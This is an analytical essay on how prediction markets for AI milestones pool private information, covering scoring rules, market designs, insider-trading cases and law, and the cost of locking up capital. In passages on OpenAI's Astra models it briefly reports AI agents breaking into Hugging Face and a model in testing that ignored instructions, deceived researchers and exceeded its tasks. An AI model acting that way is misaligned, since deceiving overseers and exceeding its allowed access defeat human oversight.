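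Metaculus scores forecasts relative to either chance or other people's forecasts. If Alice's score is relative to chance, she gains nothing by withholding what she knows about the compute. Bob will post his forecast anyway, and she can update hers when he does, so waiting only lowers her score for the days before then. If her score is relative to other forecasters, helping Bob lowers it. But the site displays the median of everyone's forecasts, so on a question with many forecasters, hers reveals little.

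The median creates a different problem when forecasters have complementary information. Suppose half of them know only that the lab has the compute, and the other half know only that the method works. They all forecast 50%, so the median is 50%, although someone who knew both facts would forecast 100%. Even when everyone reports promptly and honestly, somebody still has to work out what the others know.

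When a question about a milestone resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero. Someone who forecasts 90% from the start of a five-year question that resolves yes after one year scores 85 for that year, but only 17 over the full five years. Without this rule, people could raise their scores by forecasting close to 100% at first, when the question can only resolve yes, and lowering their forecasts near the deadline.

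Many tournament questions also begin with a period in which the site hides the median forecast, and some scores count only the forecast standing when that period ends. Forecasters can't improve those scores by waiting to see the median, but they also can't use it to improve their forecasts.

Metaculus says it averages scores over time to encourage people to update their forecasts. It acknowledges that this can give someone with good judgment a poor score if she doesn't have time to keep updating.

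### Splitting the question

A market can also pay people directly for the part of the answer they know. Suppose an exchange adds a contract with its own sponsor on whether the lab has enough compute, and the contract opens at 50%. Alice can earn a full bit on it without Bob's information.

This alone doesn't make her reveal her information sooner, because nobody else knows about the compute and she can collect that bit just as easily at the end. She earns 1.311 bits from the two contracts together if she reveals her information now, and 1.500 if she waits. But she would lose more if the market closed early, so she now needs an 87% chance of a last trade, rather than 62%, to prefer waiting to full honesty.

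The exchange could go further by replacing the original contract with a conditional one, on whether the lab will reach the milestone if it has the compute. If the lab doesn't have the compute, the exchange cancels all trades in that contract. The conditional contract opens at 50%, and Bob expects to earn 0.500 bits on it whether he trades before or after Alice. Alice earns one bit on the compute contract no matter when she trades. Neither gains by waiting, so even a small penalty for lateness would make both of them trade immediately. Multiplying the two prices gives the chance of the milestone.

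This costs the sponsor more. The sponsor would pay for an average of 0.811 bits with the original contract and 1.500 bits with the compute and conditional contracts together, because those two also reveal which ingredient is missing when the lab falls short. On the same budget, the sponsor could pay traders only 54% as much per bit. On an exchange without a sponsor, splitting a question spreads the same traders over more contracts. That could matter a good deal, since prices in the Manifold markets with fewer traders recovered only about half as much in a week during the experiment.

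Splitting a question into contracts on its parts can work even for exclusive-or questions, where no scoring rule would help. In the presidential example, adding a second contract on the Iowa result worked. But an exchange can list a contract on a part only if it can later check what happened. It can check whether a lab released a model, but usually not whether the model failed an internal safety test in March, which may be what an insider knows.

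### Paying for timely information

Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, begin by observing that markets can be too fast as well as too slow. At tennis matches, for example, people called courtsiders earn money by sending gamblers scores that everyone will get for free from the broadcast a few seconds later.

They also give an example of traders waiting, in which an event has a 2% chance of happening and each trader has an independent test that is right 80% of the time. Under the quadratic score, the third person to report earns the most, nearly four times as much as the first, so anyone who expects to be first has a reason to wait.

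Their solution is to pay each person for the difference her report makes at every moment after she submits it. The market keeps two forecasts for each trader, one that includes her report and one that leaves it out. Her payment is

∫ [*S*(forecast with her report at time *t*) − *S*(forecast without it at time *t*)] × *h*(*t*) d*t*,

where *h*(*t*) is how much the sponsor values an accurate forecast at time *t*. If her report becomes more valuable once others have reported, she collects that extra value even if she went first. If she delays, she loses what she would have earned in the meantime.

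Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that this market has an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly and immediately. In that equilibrium, people also put the best amount of effort into finding information, compared with other plans in which everyone behaves alike. In their simulations, traders in an ordinary market put too much effort into information that is easy to get, and as the number of traders grows, the excess effort cancels out almost all of the benefit.

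The proof assumes that signals are conditionally independent and that each person reports only once. Traders with such signals would already hurry to report under the logarithmic score, so the new market's main advantages are that it also works with other scores and leads to the right amount of effort.

Paying for complements this way would be expensive. Once Alice and Bob had both reported, the market would owe each of them for 0.500 bits, because each report is worth that much given the other. It would pay for 1 bit in total, although the two reports together are worth only 0.811 bits.

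### Settling a distant question early

A question about AI in 2045 has a more basic problem, which is that nobody gets paid until 2045. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, avoid this by settling the market with a later forecast instead of the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report once.
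2. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. If this is 5%, it lasts for 20 reports on average.
3. The last few traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns money for improving on the forecast before hers, with the final forecast taking the place of the outcome.

If the final forecast is *r*, a trader who moved the probability from *p* to *q* receives

*r* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

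To maximize this, Alice should report the value she expects *r* to have. The final trader knows everything the earlier reports revealed and also has their own signal. If everyone is honest, Alice's best guess of that trader's forecast is therefore her own belief about the event.

Alice might exaggerate to influence the final forecast. Her exaggeration has less effect if many people with independent evidence report after her. An exaggeration that triples the odds moves a forecast from 50% to 75%, but only from 99% to 99.7%. The last traders have the most influence over the final forecast, so they receive a flat fee.

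Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if there are enough informed traders, they share a prior, and their signals are conditionally independent, which the paper describes as a kind of substitutes condition. Without conditional independence, the final forecast may be far from the truth. If all the traders have read the same misleading report, for example, the market will reward them for agreeing with it. In the compute-and-method example, the market might end before anyone who knows about the method arrives and settle on a forecast that reflects only half the relevant information.

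Since each person reports only once, nobody can mislead others and then correct the price. But the model also fixes the order in which traders arrive. If traders could choose when to report, they might still wait to see what others knew, even though the market could end first.

### The rules on four platforms

Most of these ideas remain proposals. The main platforms where people forecast AI use simpler rules.

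| Platform | How people earn | Direct cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A logarithmic score, averaged over the life of the question | A score of zero until the first forecast |
| Manifold | Trading with an automatic dealer and with other users, in play money | None |
| Kalshi | Trading with other people through an order book, in dollars | None |
| Polymarket | Trading with other people through an order book, in cryptocurrency | None |

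On Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract that pays $1 pays the same whether a trader bought it a year or an hour before the outcome. Traders hurry only because someone else might move the price first or the contract might close. They also have a reason to wait, since buying early ties up their money for longer.

Manifold is the closest of the four to the game between Alice and Bob, because it has an automatic dealer and users can see who made each trade. Someone who holds one of two complementary pieces of information therefore has a reason to wait until the price reflects the other. The dealer doesn't use Hanson's logarithmic formula, so the 62% threshold wouldn't apply exactly.

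Kalshi is more like Kyle's market, because informed traders profit from other people's orders and the public can't see who placed each order. An insider there may spread out her trades even if she has nothing to learn from others. Polymarket also has an order book, but a public blockchain records which account made each trade. Other traders can follow an account with a good record, though an insider can avoid being followed by opening a new account.

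## What people privately know about AI progress, and how it combines

On any of these platforms, whether an insider hurries or waits depends on what she knows and what other people could add to it. AI companies' announcements, press reports and leaks from 2026 show fairly well what insiders knew before everyone else.

### What insiders know

The most obvious private information is how well an unreleased model performs. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal evaluations of Astra, then unreleased, could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Before that, anyone who had seen the evaluations knew, unlike the public, that the model was very capable and would probably come out late.

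Other insiders know about training plans. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone who learned of such a pause early could push back her forecasts for several later models at once. Fortune adds that OpenAI didn't find out about the break-in until a week later. During that week, prices wouldn't have reflected the break-in even in a market that pooled everything its traders knew.

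Staff can also see how much work AI does inside their own company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic published the figure in mid-October.

Chip supply matters over longer periods. The Information has reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom AI chip. The negotiators knew about the talks before the report, but a new chip usually takes years to reach a data center, so the news has little bearing on the next model's release date.

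The last kind of private knowledge concerns pending regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October 2026 someone leaked a draft AI bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden a good deal of state law. The people who wrote it knew what the company wanted from Congress but not whether Congress would agree, which matters more for forecasting whether the law will slow AI down.

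Insiders could make a lot of money by betting on some of these facts. The Information found that bets on the release of one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million.

### A better model that never came out

Knowing how good a model is doesn't tell you when the public will get it. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

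OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month, especially on tasks done without human help. But in testing, the new model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. An engineer who knew only how capable the model was might have bet on an October release and lost her money. A tester who knew about the deception would have done better, but she would still have had to guess how much of it the company would accept.

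A single fact can move two prices in opposite directions. The August news about Astra's cyber capabilities was a reason to raise the price of a contract on what AI can do by the end of the year and to lower the price of one on Astra's release by the end of August.

### Many readings of the same pace

Nobody can observe the general pace of AI progress directly. One researcher sees a few training runs, another sees how quickly her team's tests become too easy, and each treats what she sees as a rough estimate of that pace. These estimates are substitutes, so each adds less information once others are known. In the earlier example of a release date, where each estimate had an independent error as large as the prior uncertainty, the first estimate added 0.500 bits and the second 0.292. A tenth would add only 0.069. An insider who suspects that nine other people have similar estimates should therefore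 trade before they do.

Insiders may also make the same mistakes as one another. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked people how much AI increased the value of their work (METR 2026). On average they answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them. If heavy users of AI all overestimate its benefits for the same reason, asking more of them adds even less than if their errors were independent.

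Rival labs may be finding similar things at similar times, which would make their employees' information overlap too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) offers some support for this, as it describes recent tests that forced AI labs to rethink some of their safety assumptions. But its examples are quite different from each other, and include a synthetic virus that Stanford researchers created with AI and a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

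The public's estimates probably also draw on overlapping information. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that its users' expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent" across groups, whatever their experience. Users may have reached similar views through separate observations, or they may all have used the same product and read the same news, in which case the thousandth user's estimate adds almost no new information.

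Labs differ more in when they release models. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggests that this could put the two companies on different release schedules. Someone at Anthropic who knew how capable the next generation of models would be might therefore know very little about OpenAI's release dates.

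### A score and a bar

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra depended on how well the model performed in tests and how well OpenAI required it to perform, which different people could know. Suppose a model's safety score and the minimum score set by management are independent, and each is equally likely to be low, medium or high. The company releases the model if its score meets or exceeds the minimum.

A contract on the release opens at 67%. A tester who knows the score moves it to 33%, 67% or 100%, and her information is worth 0.306 bits. A manager who knows the bar for release can then settle the question, which adds 0.612 bits, twice as much, so each would like the other to trade first.

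Ingredients such as compute and a working method are complements too, but only if they are unrelated enough. A lab with plenty of money and good researchers is more likely to have both. Suppose each ingredient still has a 50% chance of being in place, but a lab that has one has a more than 50% chance of having the other.

| Chance that a lab with the compute also has the method | Opening price | Alice's signal, in bits | What Bob's signal then adds, in bits |
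|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| 75% | 38% | 0.549 | 0.406 |

The two signals change from complements to substitutes when the chance passes two-thirds, which corresponds to a correlation of one-third. Beyond that point, Alice's good news about the compute already means the method probably works, so Bob has less to add. These figures compare whole signals, and Alice may still gain by making hers slightly less precise.

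The same figures apply to two labs racing to reach a milestone, if a contract pays when at least one of them succeeds. If each lab has a 50% chance of success, and each fails more than two-thirds of the time when the other fails, their employees' signals are substitutes. Whether rival labs tend to succeed or fail together therefore makes a big difference to when their employees should trade.

Pieces of evidence may also be complements when a milestone's market price is low. As in the rare disease example, one piece of evidence for an unlikely milestone may be too weak to act on alone but strong enough when combined with another. Under the logarithmic score, however, separate tests are still substitutes.

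### What averages of forecasts reveal

Forecasting tournaments offer indirect evidence of how much people's information overlaps. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) studied predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. It converted each forecast into log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It then averaged the log-odds and multiplied the result by a constant, which can push the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. This method beat several common ways of combining forecasts.

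Pushing the average outwards also helps when signals are substitutes, so the forecasters did not necessarily hold complementary information, even though the group seemed to know more than any of its members. When both of the noisy tests have good results, the average forecast is 80%, but the pooled forecast is 94%. Each result multiplies the odds by 4, so the two together multiply them by 16. Averaging misses this because it takes the midpoint of the log-odds, which should be added when signals are conditionally independent.

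| What the two people know | Opening probability | Each person's forecast | Pooled forecast | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same report | 50% | 80% | 80% | Substitutes |
| Separate tests, both good | 50% | 80% | 94% | Substitutes |
| Compute and method, both in place | 25% | 50% | 100% | Complements |

Pushing the average outwards makes the forecast worse in the first row and better in the other two. If pushing improves the forecast, that suggests people know different things, but those things could be either substitutes or complements.

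The last row also shows that you have to push the forecast away from the opening probability of 25%, not away from 50%. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so multiplying them changes nothing. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that when signals are substitutes, as they define the term, moving the average away from the prior (here, the opening probability) by a constant factor guarantees better accuracy than plain averaging can. This is direct evidence that gains from pushing don't require complements.

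The size of the best push away from 50% gives some indication of how much people's evidence overlaps. Suppose many people start from 50% and see equally reliable evidence with bell-curve errors. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the best constant for multiplying the average log-odds is close to 1/ρ. A best constant of 2 would therefore imply a correlation of about one-half, and signals that overlap this much are still substitutes under the logarithmic score. This assumes that everyone uses their own evidence correctly. If people are too cautious, pushing their average away from 50% will help even when they all know the same things.

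An analyst could look for complements by checking whether events happen more often than the forecasters' combined changes in log-odds imply. In the last row, each of the two people has tripled the odds from 1:3 to 1:1. Adding both changes to the starting log-odds gives odds of 3:1, or 75%, but the event is certain. Cautious forecasters could produce the same pattern, so it would be at most weak evidence of complements.

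### Different facts or different opinions

All of this assumes a common prior, so that people who know the same facts make the same forecast. If they interpret the same facts differently, they may still disagree after sharing everything they know. Pooling their information then gives no single forecast for the price to reach, because the forecast depends on whose prior you use.

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own employees about what AI could already do and what they expected of it by 2030, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026). The two groups largely agreed about AI's current abilities. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, employed members of the public thought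 AI could do 28% of their work by 2030, while staff thought it could do 75% of theirs.

Staff were more optimistic, but they didn't rate AI's present abilities much higher than the other group did, as they probably would have if their optimism came mainly from seeing secret models. This suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about how to extrapolate. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so the groups reasoned about the consequences in much the same way.

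Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff but only 26% of the public said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Sacher and colleagues think the gap comes from such differences in experience rather than from different theories of the labor market. Experience is a kind of private information, so the survey doesn't rule out that insiders know something useful. But people who already expected rapid progress may also have been more likely to join an AI company.

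Comparing the public's expectations before and after it learns the staff's answers would help separate these explanations. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44% when pollsters repeated the public survey in September, according to Park's summary, but Anthropic didn't publish the staff's answers until October. If the public shared the staff's prior and trusted their judgment, learning those answers should move its expectations much closer to the staff's. If the gap stays the same, different priors or distrust of the company are more likely causes.

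Surveys of experts show a similar pattern. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks specialists for detailed forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half the variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from the uncertainty each expert expressed about their own answer.

That is more disagreement than private information can easily explain. For any group of forecasts of a quantity, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their average plus the spread of their forecasts around that average. If the experts shared a correct prior and used their information properly, their own squared errors would match, on average, the uncertainty they expressed. This gives

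squared error of the average = uncertainty within experts − disagreement between experts,

where each term is an average over many questions. If the two terms on the right were equal, the panel's average forecast would always be exactly right. Even with a split of 55% uncertainty and 45% disagreement, the panel's average would typically miss by only about 43% as much as a single expert. It is hard to believe that anyone can forecast AI in 2040 so well just by averaging. More likely, the experts start from different priors, or are too sure of their own views, or both.

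Experts also disagree about how AI progress works. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some believe that using AI to develop AI will make its capabilities grow explosively. Two experts could agree about every experiment so far and still disagree about this.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when AGI would arrive and considered what would enable or block it. Two panelists who expect different obstacles may give very different dates even if neither has private information. The experts on the panel may also not have the best inside information, since few outsiders can see a leading lab's unreleased models.

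### Which case fits each kind of question

The classifications in this table are inferences from the theory and the cases above, not findings by any of the researchers named here. They apply to the logarithmic score, which is a reasonable guide to a real exchange. A trader who bets to make her money grow as fast as possible gains from information exactly what the logarithmic score would pay, as long as she pays no fees and her trades don't move the price.

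| Question | Most likely relation between private signals | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| When a company will release a model, before it has decided | Complements between departments, substitutes within a team | Moderate |
| The same question, after it has decided | Substitutes | High |
| Whether any model will reach a benchmark score | Substitutes | Moderate |
| Whether a company will announce AGI within months | Complements | Low |
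| When AI will reach human level, years ahead | Substitutes, with little private information to reveal | Moderate |

**Release dates.** Before a company has chosen a date, learning that its model passed a safety test hardly helps anyone guess whether it has enough servers. If the planned date then passes without a release, someone who knows that the model passed will suspect a lack of servers. The two signals are complements because each is more informative about the other once the outcome is known. But a whole team usually knows each fact, and colleagues with the same information have reason to race each other to trade. Once management has fixed the date, the engineer, the marketing manager and the lawyer all know it, and whoever trades first takes most of the profit.

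**Benchmark scores.** Most private signals about benchmark scores are estimates of how fast models are improving and how hard the remaining problems are. Employees of rival labs also know different facts, such as their own model's latest score. Those facts would be complements if the labs' successes were unrelated, but they are substitutes if the labs keep pace with each other closely enough. That seems likely for companies that use similar methods and hardware, though the evidence is thin. A contract that counts only published scores is closer to a release-date question, because a lab can reach a score without publishing it.

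A contract on an AGI announcement depends on what a company builds and what it calls it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI greeted customers with that slogan when it launched the model in September 2026. A researcher who had tested the model beforehand might not have known about the slogan, and a publicist who had written it might not have known whether an exchange would count it as an official announcement of AGI, since some contracts exclude looser phrases such as "near-AGI". These pieces of information are worth more together, though confidence in this is low because one executive could easily know most of them.

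Forecasts of AGI itself cover a longer period. At the time of The Information's report, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after it. Insiders' knowledge of the next few models covers only a small part of that time. They mostly have overlapping estimates of the same pace of progress, so they have no strong reason to wait for each other to trade. The price of a contract on AGI in the 2030s may barely move for months simply because nobody has much private information about it.

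## What delays information in AI markets today

Very little of the money on prediction markets goes to questions about AI. Asterisk found that about 90% of trading on Kalshi is on sports. On Polymarket, sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of trading. By March 2026 the two exchanges had a few dozen markets on which lab would have the best model on a given date, with $25 million of trading in total. That is about 42 minutes' worth of the exchanges' combined trading on all subjects, which Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, puts at more than $6 billion a week.

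Thin trading seems to matter most for long-running markets. Asterisk found that more heavily traded markets had more accurate prices among those that lasted at least 90 days, but found no clear relationship for shorter ones.

### Prices in 2026

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays if the company announces by a stated date that it has attained AGI, and the exchange does not verify the claim. The price for an announcement before 2030 was 42% in early February 2026, according to PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (2026), and 44% in April, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*

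Shorter contracts are bets on which company is ahead. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports Polymarket's October prices for the best model at the end of the month. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorize the answers. Some AI contracts attract very little money. For example, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed only $319,365 of trading in November.

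| Question | Exchange | Date of price | Price | Closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027? | Kalshi | April 2026 | 15% | End of 2026 |
| Before 2028? | Kalshi | April 2026 | 26% | End of 2027 |
| Before 2030? | Kalshi | April 2026 | 44% | End of 2029 |
| Whose model will lead LiveBench's coding ranking? | Kalshi | August 27, 2026 | Anthropic, nearly 60% | December 31, 2026 |
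| Who will have the best model at the end of October? | Polymarket | October 13, 2026 | Google 70%, Anthropic 23% | October 31, 2026 |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it goes public? | Polymarket | November 2026 | $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, 65.5% | December 31, 2027 |

The questions on Manifold and Metaculus are about AGI itself rather than a company's announcement. Around late 2025, Manifold's odds of AGI by 2036 were even. By October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was November 2030 for the first general AI system and September 2027 for a "weakly general" one, which has to meet easier criteria.

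### Bets placed just before a launch

OpenAI fired an employee in February 2026 after an internal investigation found that the person had used confidential information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. Thirteen wallets with no trading history, all opened in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser, bet $309,486 on the launch date.

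If those owners worked at OpenAI, they had probably known the date for longer than that, because a company has to prepare a launch. The theory predicts a race to trade when many employees know a date, but bets in the last 40 hours look more like waiting.

But there are simpler explanations than strategy for why insiders trade late. A planned launch can slip, but this becomes less likely as the date approaches without a postponement, so someone who buys two days ahead avoids most of that risk. The way analysts find suspicious trades probably also exaggerates how late insiders act, because a new account that bets heavily just before an announcement stands out, while an employee who bought a month earlier from an account she had used for years would probably pass for a good forecaster.

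Court papers are more useful for studying timing because they can record when an insider learned something. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with fraud over Polymarket bets on Google's list of the year's top searches. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he traded shortly after opening confidential data, risked $2,754,092 between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) says he allegedly bet first on Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to another musician, d4vd, when Google's internal figures changed.

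This looks like immediate trading. It also shows what an insider risks by being early, because the first bet was on the wrong musician.

The market price was still far from the truth when Spagnuolo was buying. Polymarket put d4vd's chances near zero, according to the complaint as reported by Fortune (2026), and Dubach says the account paid about 5 cents. On an order book, Spagnuolo could buy only what others offered to sell. He spread the money over seven weeks and about 25 contracts, which is closer to how the insider trades in Kyle's model, although the changing data would also explain some of the repeated trades.

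The Google case concerns search rankings, but the same account had earlier made more than $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model, according to Dubach. He also describes an automated search of Polymarket that found accounts "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates. At least one of those accounts traded on nothing else. Another service says that roughly 85% of the trades it flags win. That figure means little without the prices, since a bet bought at 85 cents should win 85% of the time anyway.

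Some traders now run programs that copy the trades of suspected insiders. This can make prices reflect inside information sooner, because the first suspicious purchase attracts buyers who have no such information themselves.

All these figures show when people bet, but not how far the price moved or how long that took. They are reasonable evidence that insiders trade on short AI contracts, but much weaker evidence that prices reflect what insiders know any earlier than the last day or two.

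### Information that the law keeps out

Many people with private information about AI can't legally trade on it. In March 2026, David Miller, the CFTC's head of enforcement, called it a "myth" that insider trading law doesn't apply to prediction markets (Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Warns Against Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* (2026)). Today's General Counsel's *CFTC Cracking Down on Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) identifies two main provisions. Rule 180.1 bans trading on information that the trader has misappropriated, and section 4c(a)(4) of the Commodity Exchange Act covers information from inside the government.

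Dubach explains that Rule 180.1 applies to trades on private information only when the trader has breached a duty to someone, so a farmer may trade grain futures on what she knows about her own crop. An engineer who has promised to keep her employer's plans secret would breach such a duty by betting on them, but a stranger who overheard her in a restaurant generally would not.

As of early December 2026, the courts had not settled how far this law reaches. One dispute is whether event contracts are "swaps", a kind of financial contract under the CFTC's authority. That question is part of the case against a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* that the judge left the question for the trial, which was about to begin. Sidley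 thinks the swap argument may be harder to make in the Google case, because Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices while a list of popular searches mainly affects Google.

Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, but an appeals court ruled in 2025 that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has independent economic value to the company. A lab's unreleased test results would probably meet that standard more easily than the date of a minor product launch. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). In *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, de Silva (2026) disputes the CFTC's reliance on Rule 180.1 more generally.

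Enforcement against insider trading is spreading. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). Kalshi bans insider trading, asks people in its most sensitive markets about their jobs and has opened a channel for whistleblowers (商傳媒, 2026, *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機*). Polymarket's chief executive, by contrast, said in 2025 that he liked the financial incentive to "divulge information to the market".

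An engineer who obeys these rules keeps her information out of the market entirely, and the price reflects it only when her company makes an announcement. In the compute-and-method example, if Alice can't trade, Bob still contributes 0.311 bits, but the market loses the other 0.500, or 62% of what the two of them know. With the noisy tests it would lose only 40%, because Bob's result partly overlaps with hers. So a ban on insiders removes a larger share of the information when what they know complements what other traders know.

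Even a very small risk can keep a sensible person out of a small market. The insider in the earlier example of Kyle's model expected to make $5,000. If her job is worth $1 million to her over the coming years, a 1% chance of losing it costs her $10,000 on average, not counting the possibility of prison.

A market that didn't enforce insider trading rules might not reveal information any faster. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that uninformed traders may leave if they believe they keep losing to insiders. In Kyle's model, halving the uninformed trading would halve an insider's profit, and at some point the profit would be too small for her to bother trading.

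### The cost of locking up money

Someone who buys a ten-year contract gives up whatever else she could have earned with the money. At a safe return of 4% a year, $1 grows to $1.48 in ten years. If a contract pays $1 with probability *q* and nothing otherwise, buying it at price *p* beats the safe return only if

*q* > 1.48*p*.

Someone who thinks AGI is 60% likely by the deadline should therefore buy only below 40.5 cents. By the same reasoning, since the other side of the bet costs 1 − *p* and pays with probability 1 − *q*, she should bet against AGI only if *p* is above 73 cents. Between those prices, she does better not to trade.

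| Time until the contract settles | Prices at which she won't trade, with no interest | With 3% interest on her stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 57.7 to 61.5 cents | 59.4 to 60.4 cents |
| 5 years | 49.3 to 67.1 cents | 56.7 to 62.2 cents |
| 10 years | 40.5 to 73.0 cents | 52.8 to 64.8 cents |

If a ten-year contract pays no interest, the range of prices at which a trader has no reason to buy or sell is 32.4 cents wide, whatever probability she assigns to the event. Even if everyone agreed that an event had a 1% chance, the price could stay at 33 cents because no one would have a reason to correct it.

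Interest on the stake narrows the range of prices at which a trader won't trade, and the range disappears if the platform pays as much as she could earn elsewhere. In the last column, the platform pays interest whether or not she wins. But traders can earn different returns elsewhere. If the platform paid no interest, a trader who expects 10% a year from shares in AI companies wouldn't trade between 23 and 85 cents. People who expect rapid AI progress may well have the most attractive alternatives.

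A Kalshi contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 traded at 44% in April 2026, with about 3.7 years left. If money in a position earned no interest, nobody who put the probability between 35% and 51% would have gained by trading at that price. With 3% interest, the range would have been 42% to 46%. A trader could sell early, but that helps only if others come to share their view before the deadline.

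Locking up money also gives traders less reason to rush to reveal substitutes. Suppose Alice and Bob again have the two noisy tests, in a market that uses Hanson's rule and opens at 50%. Each must deposit the most they could lose, and the deposit earns no interest until the market settles. Each moves the price only as far as is worthwhile. The table shows Alice's expected profit after subtracting the 4% a year she could have earned on her deposit.

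| Time until settlement | If Alice trades first, in bits | If Alice trades after Bob, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| 5 years | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| 1 year | 0.229 | 0.135 |
| None | 0.278 | 0.182 |

If Alice trades ten years before the deadline, she earns almost nothing and her trade reveals her news to Bob. She would make about 19 times as much by waiting until the final year, even if Bob traded before her. Alice and Bob compete to trade first again as the deadline approaches and the cost of the deposit falls.

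In the top row, with ten years to go, Alice would rather trade second, so her test and Bob's have become complements. One good result raises her estimate to 80%, which is barely enough to justify tying up money at a price of 50 cents. Two good results raise it to 94%, which is more than enough. A long wait therefore has the same effect as the company's 90% threshold for launching a product. In this example, Alice begins to prefer trading second when the wait reaches about eight years.

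### What the contract will count as AGI

Traders also have to predict how the exchange will interpret its own question. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares three prominent forecasts that seem to be about the same thing. The annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining the term. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050, but for an AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will be able to take over coding at an AI company. The 23-year gap between the first two dates comes partly from disagreement about progress and partly from different meanings of "AGI".

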